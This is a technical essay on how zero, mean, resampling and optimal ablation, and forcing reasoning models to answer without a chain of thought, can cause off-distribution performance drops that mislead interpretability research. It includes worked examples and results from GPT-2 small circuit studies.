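# Off-distribution artifacts when ablating activations or forcing language models to answer without reasoning

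## Why can a drop in performance mislead?

Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network matter for a task. Researchers replace part of the network's computation while it runs and measure how far its performance drops. A similar experiment has become common with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers remove the written reasoning and count how many more answers are wrong. In both experiments, a large drop often means that the model was using what was removed. But the model still has to compute with whatever replaces the missing part. If the replacement is unlike anything that occurred in training, performance can drop for that reason alone, whether or not the missing part was useful.

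### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At every token position the network carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer, the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write what happens at layer $l$ as

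$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z$ is the residual stream at one position, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m$ the output of its MLP block. Attention consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) works on each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits. The plus signs in the formula matter for what follows: a layer adds to the stream, every later layer reads the sum, and so a change to the output of a single head can reach everything above it.

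A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, such as the output of a head or an entry in the residual stream. The ablations discussed here change only the activations.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes in words before answering. Users first got models to write these steps by asking in the prompt, and developers have since trained models to write them by default. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these reasoning-trained models sometimes generate thousands of tokens before an answer. In the usual format, which *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) describes, the reasoning appears between two special tokens, followed by the final solution steps and the answer. The text between the two tokens is called the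 think block. Besides explaining the answer, the think block gives the model more computation. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, but each token the model writes gives it another pass, which can draw on all the text before it.

### Two ways of taking something away

The first intervention works on activations. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component $A$ in a model $M$ as a gap between the ablated model and the intact one:

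$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

Here $P$ measures error, so a larger gap means a more important component. The choice of ablation baseline is implicit in the formula. The baseline is the value that replaces the activation, which the network needs in order to run. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a stated set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on another, randomly drawn input.

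*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts an early example from 2019. Michel and colleagues set the output of individual attention heads in the language model BERT to zero and measured how much accuracy fell for each. BERT has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 144 evaluations per task. Most of the heads contributed very little.

The second intervention works on text. Many models have a setting that turns reasoning off or down to a minimum. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a thinking budget of zero, and used the switch built into the Qwen3 models. Experimenters who control the text that the model continues can also fill in the think block themselves. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large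 Reasoning Models* (2025) describes leaving the block empty or inserting a dummy sentence saying that the thinking is finished. All of these are forms of no-thinking mode. An experimenter can also let the model begin to reason, then stop it partway and demand an answer (a forced answer), or edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the altered text. In every case, the experimenter measures how much accuracy the model loses.

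### What off-distribution means

An input is off-distribution when it is unlike the inputs the model receives in training and normal use. If a model was always trained with a long chain of thought in its think block, a think block containing only one dummy sentence may well be off-distribution. An activation is off-distribution when no ordinary input would produce that value, or combination of values, at that point in the network. In an ablation experiment, the text is often ordinary and only the activations are off-distribution.

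Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples, and each adjustment depends on the activations those examples produce. The later layers still compute an output from activations that never occur in training, but nothing in training made that output sensible. Li and Janson give this as the reason why a badly chosen replacement can hurt performance by making later activations incoherent.

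An activation of zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, and there is no general reason to expect it to be neutral. A thermostat whose broken sensor reports zero degrees turns the heating on full, because it cannot register that the temperature is unknown. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) raises the possibility that a zero inside a network can similarly be so unusual that it sends a strong signal of its own to the components that read it.

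The shared residual stream makes this problem worse. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing a component irrelevant to the task could push later components off-distribution, including some that may be relevant. Accuracy would then fall, making the irrelevant component look important.

Mean and resampling ablation keep a model closer to its usual activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that these methods also remove less information, because they delete only what varies across the chosen set of inputs. Both methods can still produce unusual activations. An average of many vectors may be a vector that no single input produces, and a value taken from another input may be inconsistent with what the network has computed from the current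 one.

### Two explanations for one number

Accuracy can fall after one of these interventions because the model was using the component or the reasoning and does worse without it. It can also fall because the replacement put the model in a state that training never prepared it for. Both causes may contribute to the same drop, in unknown proportions. For activations, Li and Janson call the harm from losing information about the input "deletion" and the harm from false or inconsistent information in the replacement "spoofing". The size of the drop does not show which cause is responsible, because an unfamiliar state can by itself reduce a working model to guessing.

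Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers before language models. They commonly tested an explanation of a classifier's output by deleting the pixels it marked as important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) examined this kind of test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, scored 76.68% on the ImageNet collection of photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. The remaining pixels still held enough information for new networks, trained from scratch on images with the same proportion of pixels missing, to reach 63.53%, so the drop to 0.5% does not show that those pixels were nearly useless.

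So most of the information was still there, but the first network could not use it in that form. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network is a different network, and it may have learned to rely on cues that the original ignored. We therefore can't assume that lost information accounts for the 13 points that the new networks failed to recover and unfamiliarity for the other 63. But the experiment shows that a large drop in performance without retraining is poor evidence of how much information the deletion removed.

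In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2-7B has up to four activations per input that are far larger than the rest. The largest was around 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. When the researchers set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, mean accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would score on tests with mostly two or four options. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations did no harm. But when they replaced the massive activations with their average values, computed on unrelated text, accuracy was 68.94%. The drop from zeroing therefore doesn't show that these activations hold vital information about each question.

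Together, the two results show that the model needs a large constant from these activations but doesn't use them to store anything about the question. The activations hardly vary from one input to the next, and the variation they do have doesn't matter for the tests. The constant matters because later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry it. Zero ablation removes the constant part of an activation along with the part that varies, so a drop in performance doesn't show which part the model needed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, accordingly treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs a head under complete removal, and not as an estimate of what the head does in normal operation.

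The collapse also happens only in some models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Replacing them with their mean left perplexity about the same in both models. The paper found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, so the effect of zero ablation in one model is weak evidence of its effect in another.

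Written reasoning provides a less clear example. *CALM* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning-trained model, on mathematics problems from OlympiadBench. The experimenters asked for trial answers during the reasoning and looked at the point where consecutive trial answers first agreed. Answers forced at this point were right 46.0% of the time, against 56.4% when the model reasoned to the end. *CALM* interprets the drop as the result of removing later derivations and the chance to revise a wrong answer. That is quite plausible, but the cut also made the model answer in the middle of a chain of thought, where its training would ordinarily have had it continue. The 10.4-point drop alone does not show how much of the loss came from that, and there is no obvious equivalent of mean ablation to provide a second measurement.

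Not every such drop is an artifact. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) contains a theorem about maximally serial tasks, roughly those whose steps must be done in order and do not fit into a fixed number of passes. If an experimenter replaces the chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content, accuracy on such a task must fall to the limit that the task imposes on a model without a chain. Training on the replacement would not help, because the limit is on what a transformer can compute at all. The loss is therefore real, even if the replacement was also unfamiliar to the model. It is usually much harder to tell whether a particular benchmark question belongs to this class.

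### When the drop is too small

A model can also depend on a component whose ablation causes only a small drop in performance. McGrath and colleagues ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found cases where a later attention layer increased its contribution and partly compensated for the ablation, an effect known as self-repair. A researcher who looked only at the final output would underestimate the ablated layer's importance.

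A similar problem occurs with written reasoning. If an experimenter deletes a step from a chain of thought and lets the model continue, the model may write the step again, a problem that Macar (2025) discusses in *Thought Branches*. The edited run then ends much like the original, so the step appears not to have mattered.

A model may also keep reasoning outside the think block, which is known as thinking leakage. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) examined the visible text that six language models produced before their final answers. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Comparing its performance with thinking on and off would therefore compare two kinds of written reasoning, and a small difference would be weak evidence of whether the model needs to reason. In the five models whose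 thinking could be switched off fully, stricter instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, and mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. This fall is also hard to interpret, because most of the responses still contained something besides the answer.

Lei and colleagues confine their claims to visible text and leave open what the network computes internally. Some evidence suggests that this matters. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on difficult science questions and scored how its hidden states (the residual stream at each layer) changed as it generated text. The score was highest with thinking switched off, even though the outputs were shortest. The paper suggests that the model had compressed its reasoning into fewer tokens, but the hidden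 states might also have changed more because the model was working under unfamiliar conditions.

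## How much of a drop is lost information, and how much is a misleading replacement?

Comparing performance drops under different replacement values can help separate the two causes, which a single drop can't do. If two replacement values carry equally little information about the input but the model does worse with one of them, lost information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson use this reasoning in their method. They search for the replacement that does the least harm and attribute any further harm under other replacements to the replacements themselves.

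### The ablation loss gap

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have performed a task, at best, without the component. An experimenter can use the ablation loss gap (the ablated model's error minus the intact model's) to answer this only after deciding what counts as error and as being without the component.

The error on each input is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ablated and intact models' next-token probabilities, so the ablated model is compared with the intact model rather than with the correct answers. The divergence is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The intact model therefore has zero error by definition, and the gap in error between the two models is the ablated model's average divergence from the intact one.

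For a model to be without a component, the replacement value must be statistically independent of the input. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Zero ablation and mean ablation are total because they use the same value for every input, and resampling ablation is total because it takes the value from an unrelated input. In a partial ablation, the replacement can still depend on the input. Adding random noise to an activation is partial because some of the original value remains, and counterfactual ablation is partial because the paired input shares most of its text with the original.

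Every total ablation deletes everything the component carried about the input, so differences in their effects must come from spoofing. Li and Janson describe two forms of spoofing. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from the rest of the network, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

Deleting information is easy to confuse with making a model mistake one input for another. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart, and always gives the right label a probability of 1. If the model no longer had the component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and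 the loss is infinite.

### A worked example

A less extreme case shows how far apart the usual baselines can be. A component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the task is to say which. A later layer takes the component's output $a$ and computes the logit $2(a-5)$ for the answer "6", which gives that answer the probability

$$p(\text{"6"}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a-5)}}$$

and leaves the rest for "4". The intact model gives the right answer a probability of 88.1% on every input. Here we score the model against the true labels, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. For the intact model, it is 0.127.

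| Replacement | Logit for "6" | Loss when the answer is "4" | Loss when the answer is "6" | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Resampled value (4 or 6) | −2 or 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The component's output distinguishes two equally likely cases, so it carries one bit of information. Each replacement removes that bit, yet the gap under zero ablation is more than eight times the gap under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the later layer gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of "4", while the intact model's odds never exceed about 7.4 to 1. The loss is therefore very large on the half of the inputs where the answer is "6". Resampling keeps the odds at their usual size, but they favour the wrong answer half the time. Mean ablation gives even odds, which is correct when the information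 is gone.

Accuracy alone would hide these differences, because it falls from 100% to 50% under all three ablations. The model is right on half of the inputs under zero ablation and under resampling. Under mean ablation the two answers tie, so choosing between them at random would also be right half the time.

The component in this network only outputs 4 or 6, so the least harmful replacement, 5, is off-distribution. Resampling always inserts a value the component normally produces, yet it does nearly twice as much damage. An off-distribution activation is therefore not necessarily misleading.

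Li and Janson make a similar point about real networks. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that no input would produce. If that alone made an ablation invalid, hardly any would be valid. Li and Janson instead judge a replacement by how later layers process it. Even a common value can mislead those layers, while an unprecedented one does no harm if they treat it just like the original.

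### The smallest possible gap

Optimal ablation replaces the activation with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss on the task. Write $\mathcal{M}_A(X,a)$ for the model's output on input $X$ when the experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$, and $\mathcal{M}(X)$ for the intact model's output. The average loss with a given constant is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a g(a)$$

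where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the average runs over the task's inputs, and $a^*$ is the optimal constant. The gap under optimal ablation, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, equals $g(a^*)$.

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can have a smaller gap. Take any total ablation and call its replacement value $R$, which may be random. Its gap is the average loss over both the inputs and the values of $R$. Now consider only the cases where $R$ takes some particular value $a$. Because $R$ is independent of the input, these cases contain the same mixture of inputs as before, so their average loss is $g(a)$. Averaging over all the values of $R$ gives

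$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R\,[g(R)] \;\geq\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

since an average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it.

The worked example follows this pattern. Resampling inserts 4 or 6, and either value used as a constant gives an average loss of 1.13. The constant 5 gives 0.69, the lowest loss of any constant. (With true labels, we also subtract the intact loss of 0.127 from both figures, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The proof does not cover partial ablations, because their replacement values depend on the input. For instance, replacing an activation with itself gives a gap of zero.

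Because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either, Li and Janson conclude that all excess over $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ comes from spoofing. In the worked example, the excess is 4.31 of the 4.87 under zero ablation and 0.43 of the 1.00 under resampling.

The mean is optimal in the example because the two answers are equally common and the later layer treats them symmetrically. Li and Janson give a more general condition: the mean is the best constant if the model's output depends linearly on the activation, with coefficients independent of that activation, and squared distance measures the error. Language models are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor choice. No formula gives the best constant in such a model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For an attention head, they allow only constants in the directions in which that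 head can write to the residual stream, so the replacement can't add a signal that the head could never add.

One could also train the model to treat a particular value as neutral. Dropout, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so later layers learn that a zero carries no information. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately. But the training changes the model under study, as retraining did for Hooker and colleagues' image classifiers. It also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what each one does.

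### Measurements in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, by ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, here "John". For counterfactual ablation, they took the replacement activations from the same sentence with different random names.

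| Baseline | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

If the excess is spoofing, then the effect of the replacement makes up most of the gap for the median component, about 89% under zero ablation, 82% under resampling and 67% under mean ablation. Gradient descent may have missed the best constants, in which case the true shares on these inputs would be slightly higher.

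The rank correlations measure how closely each method agrees with counterfactual ablation on the ranking of components by importance. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation for comparison because the paired sentences differ only in the names, so the inserted activation mostly fits with the rest of the network. They consider it probably the best of the earlier measures where suitable pairs exist. Optimal ablation agrees with it most closely and doesn't need pairs.

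Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, however. Its average gap is more than eight times the average under optimal ablation, although the two methods give similar gaps for the median component, so a minority of components must have far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. This is probably because some heads carry names, and the counterfactual activation gives them the wrong name, which is also a form of spoofing.

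Further evidence comes from circuits, which are small parts of a network that can do a task more or less alone. To test a circuit, researchers ablate all the connections outside it. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under each baseline. When they kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, the gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but leaves a larger gap, and Li and Janson present this as evidence that spoofing causes most of the gap. For counterfactual ablation at this circuit size, the 32% difference supports a weaker claim, that spoofing causes about a third of the gap.

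Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under the older baselines, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections than the handmade one and gaps 84–85% smaller. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%. If the handmade circuit does contain the main mechanism, its poor scores under the older baselines probably came from misleading values in the ablated parts.

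### Later tests

The main later test is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that analyse the inside of language models. *MIB* compared circuits found with optimal, mean and counterfactual ablation. Its score measures how much a circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's across many circuit sizes. Zero is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits scored 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with counterfactual ablation. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a newer small model, the scores in the same order were 0.16, 0.18 and 0.15 on that task, and 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07 on multiple-choice questions.

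The test favoured counterfactual ablation over optimal ablation because Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual ablation to score every circuit, and they say its advantage was therefore expected. They also fitted optimal ablation's constants before searching for circuits, to save computation, whereas Li and Janson had fitted them during the search. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues directly checked how well each method identified the right connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73.

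The benchmark gives little reason to prefer optimal ablation to the mean when searching for circuits, but it did not measure how much of a single component's gap comes from spoofing. Mueller and colleagues also found that optimal ablation took too long to run on their larger models.

Some later studies mention optimal ablation but don't use it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes it but compares its zero-ablation results only with mean ablation, and *Thinking Sparks!* leaves it for future work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests the same task in GPT-2 small with zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian values, but not optimal ones. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as a 2024 result for one task in one small model.

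GPT-2 may also be unusual. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small sets of units in seven model families and compared the drops under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in five families, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.541 in GPT-2. The paper notes that mean activations are very close to zero in the five families but often differ significantly from zero in GPT-2. Zero ablation may therefore be little worse than mean ablation in those newer models. But their agreement wouldn't show that either is free of spoofing, since another constant could be better than both.

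### What the optimal gap can miss

Optimal ablation removes only the spoofing that a better constant can avoid. Suppose the later layer in the worked example gave "6" a logit of 2 for any value above 5 and −2 for anything else. No constant would produce even odds, and every constant would have a gap of 1.00. The component still carries one bit and the intact loss is still 0.127, so 0.43 of the gap is spoofing that the method can't detect. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that means "unknown".

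The constant can also carry information about the task, even though it carries none about any particular input. Suppose that 99% of the inputs in the original example had the answer "6". Scored against true labels, the best constant would be about 7.30, well outside the component's natural range. The later layer would then always give "6" a probability of 99%, and the average loss would be 0.056. This is lower than the intact model's 0.127 because the constant would supply the base rate, which the intact model wasn't using. The gap would therefore be negative, and removing the component would appear to have improved the model.

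Li and Janson avoid negative gaps by scoring against the intact model's own predictions, since no ablated model can match those better than the intact model itself. In the same example, the best constant would then be about 5.96 and the gap 0.015. But the experimenter would still have fitted the constant to the answers common in this task, and the same component could get a different constant in a different task.

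Fitting thousands of constants, as in the circuit experiments, also risks teaching the model the task. Li and Janson checked this by fitting constants around randomly chosen circuits. On indirect object identification, the random circuits had an average gap of 2.72, against 0.18 for the circuit their search found. On a second task, completing a year with a later one, the figures were 0.90 and 0.03. They fitted the constants for the random circuits only briefly, but in a smaller check, further training helped these circuits little. This is good evidence that constants alone can't make an arbitrary part of the network do the task.

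It is weaker evidence that the constants leave the model's usual way of doing the task unchanged. Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model was not using before, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. I put less weight on this argument than they do, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* studies how to recover backup components in this same model and task.

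A small optimal gap may show that the rest of the network can perform well without a component, even if the network uses that component in an ordinary run.

Researchers also mean different things by a component's importance, and Li and Janson say they don't define it entirely precisely. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do if the component's output were replaced with the most favourable constant. Resampling is better for measuring how the model typically behaves when a component carries information from the wrong input. Guaranteeing that a component can't disrupt the output requires looking for the most harmful replacement.

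Zero ablation measures something different again, because it also removes the constant part of a component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it partly because the versions of mean ablation it tested often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The choice matters for the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied. The model collapses when these activations are set to zero but works just as well when they are set to their averages. Their optimal gap is therefore probably small, and by that measure they would count as unimportant.

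## Do zero, mean and resampling ablation give the same answer?

Zero ablation and mean ablation lead to opposite conclusions about massive activations because the two methods remove different things. Both mean and resampling ablation need a reference dataset, the set of inputs that supplies the replacement values. Relative to that set, an activation $a(x)$ on an input $x$ is the sum of an average, $\mu$, and a deviation that depends on the input:

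$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the mean $\mu$ and the deviation $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes $\delta(x)$. Resampling ablation also keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$, the deviation on another input $x'$ from the set.

A drop in performance therefore means something different in each case. Under zero ablation, the model does worse when the component contributes nothing. Under mean ablation, it does worse without the component's information about how this input differs from the others in the set. Under resampling ablation, it does worse when that information describes a different input.

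The methods also move the activation by different amounts. The table below gives the average squared distance between the original activation and its replacement, assuming the test inputs come from the reference set. Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the deviations. The last column uses the earlier example of a component that outputs 4 or 6 equally often.

| Replacement | Average squared distance | Example |
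|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\lvert\mu\rvert^2 + \sigma^2$ | 26 |
| Resampled value | $2\sigma^2$ | 2 |
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 1 |

When the average activation is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are almost the same. Zero ablation moves the activation further than resampling only if the average is larger than the typical deviation from it, and the distance moved is only a rough guide to how much damage the ablation does.

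### Why the reference dataset matters

Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ depend on the reference set the experimenter picks. In indirect object identification, every prompt stops where a name should come next. Suppose one attention head signals that the next word is a name. The signal is present on all these prompts, so it is also present in their average, and mean ablation preserves it. In general web text the next word is usually not a name, so the signal is mostly absent from the average and mean ablation removes it. Miller and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage, because a narrow reference set lets a researcher study one task while leaving general grammatical processing in place.

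Mean ablation with averages over web text is equivalent to zero ablation only for signals that average to zero across ordinary text. Sun and colleagues found that the model kept working when they replaced activations with averages from unrelated text, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

Experimenters also choose whether to take a separate average for each token position or a single average across all of them. Separate averages preserve information that depends only on position. Miller and colleagues show how much this information can matter, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves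 this information intact and makes the connection look unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection look essential.

An earlier study had used this network to test three algorithms that search for circuits. The algorithms searched with resampling ablation or an approximation to it, but the study scored them against the connections that the network needs under zero ablation, and none scored perfectly. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections needed under resampling ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly, so the imperfect scores had come from using different ablation baselines for searching and scoring.

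### Averaging activations or averaging effects

Mean ablation averages the activations first and then runs the model once. A researcher could instead run the model with many different replacement values and average its outputs. If $f(x,a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ with the component set to $a$, the two quantities are

$$f\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}[a']\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, a')\big]$$

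where $a'$ is a value drawn from the reference set. They are equal if the output depends linearly on the activation, which in a language model it generally doesn't.

Inserting the mean and averaging predictions give different results in the threshold version of the earlier example, where the later layer gives the answer "6" a logit of 2 for any value above 5 and −2 for anything else. Mean ablation inserts 5, so the model always gives "4" a probability of 88%. If the experimenter instead runs the model once with 4 and once with 6 and averages the two predictions, each answer gets 50%, which is the right response to missing information. The loss is then 0.69, which is lower than any constant could achieve, compared with 1.13 under mean ablation.

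The result also depends on when the experimenter averages. The usual resampling experiment scores each run separately and then averages the scores, which again gives a loss of 1.13 in this example. A model that is confidently wrong half the time gets a bad score even if its average prediction is balanced.

Some researchers regard mean ablation and resampling with a single draw as low-compute approximations to the output averaged over many draws. Mean ablation is accurate when later layers are close to linear, and a single draw is accurate on average but very noisy. Computing the averaged output takes many runs per input, and the individual runs need not resemble the average.

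The size of the reference set also matters. An average of activations over $n$ randomly drawn inputs still contains some of their individual deviations, and its mean squared distance from the original activation is $(1 + 1/n)\,\sigma^2$. With $n = 1$ this is resampling ablation, and with very large $n$ it is mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found that the score of the handmade circuit for indirect object identification rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. This may be because averages over a few prompts still push the model towards particular wrong names, and larger averages push it less.

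### How far circuit scores can move

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list in the design of a circuit test. Others include whether to replace a component's output for every later component or only along particular connections, and whether to ablate at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

For indirect object identification, the score is the model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the other name in the prompt. The circuit's score is given as a percentage of the intact model's. The researchers who found the circuit by hand reported 87%. They ablated whole attention heads, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

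Miller and colleagues found systematically lower scores when they used resampling instead of averages, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components, not individual connections. Switching from components to connections also had a large effect. It raised the median score well above 100% under the version of the test that best matched the original description of the circuit, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The replacement value is therefore only one reason published scores disagree, and comparing two studies that differ in several choices can't show how much it contributed.

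The result also depends on whether one divides the circuit's total preference by the model's or averages the scores for each prompt. Suppose the intact model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The total preference is 4 for the circuit and 4.1 for the model, which gives a score of 98%. But the scores for the separate prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The 87% figure came from dividing the totals. Averaging the separate scores gave substantially higher results, and a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have an average score near 100% and still match the model badly on many prompts.

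The baselines also gave very different results in a four-layer model that completes parameter descriptions in Python code. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the model's published circuit, the circuit performed much better with mean ablation than with resampling ablation, so the choice of baseline partly determined whether the circuit appeared to explain the behaviour.

Their clearest case is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that helps the model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at roughly 33%, the same as guessing. Under resampling, accuracy was 0% both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit alone. A model with no information should do no worse than guessing, so the replacement activations must have pushed it toward wrong answers. The experimenters had paired each athlete with one from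 a different sport, so the inserted activations always supported a wrong answer.

This is therefore strictly counterfactual ablation, although Miller and colleagues class it as resampling. If the replacements had come from athletes chosen at random from three equally common sports, about a third would have supported the right answer, and the fully ablated model would have scored about 33% again. The pairing alone explains why the model failed completely instead of scoring at chance.

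The result doesn't refute the original study of the sports circuit, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component the task needs. Removing the circuit itself destroyed performance under both baselines, which supports the study's claim about where recall happens.

### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only choose the right name, given that a name comes next.

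Critics of this view argue that one ablation is correct once the question is precise enough. For example, reproducing a behaviour from scratch requires every part that contributes to it, including parts that never vary, so zero ablation is the right test for finding what is needed. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both accept that different questions call for different ablations.

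Researchers disagree more over mean ablation and resampling. Miller and colleagues say that often neither is clearly the correct choice. Critics reply that both methods approximate the averaged output, so if their results conflict, at least one approximation is poor. Others defend mean ablation as more than a convenient approximation. They point out that resampling biases the model towards one particular wrong output, which an experimenter who only wants to delete information has no reason to do.

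Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree and both be right, because zero ablation removes a constant that mean ablation keeps, and it is reasonable either to count that constant as part of the task or not. By Li and Janson's argument, however, any difference between mean ablation and resampling from the same reference set is due to spoofing, not deletion. The idea that the ablation determines the task therefore fits the choice between zero and mean much better than the choice between mean and resampling.

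### Repeating a study with another baseline

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides the most thorough check of how often a published conclusion would change under another baseline. It looked for circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. It tested whether a circuit is consistent (the same parts matter from one example to the next) and specific (ablating it harms its own task more than other tasks).

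Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. With the study's main search method, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's common circuit, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. For circuits made of individual neurons, the median was only 3.9%, but ablating a task's own circuit did much more harm than ablating other tasks' circuits.

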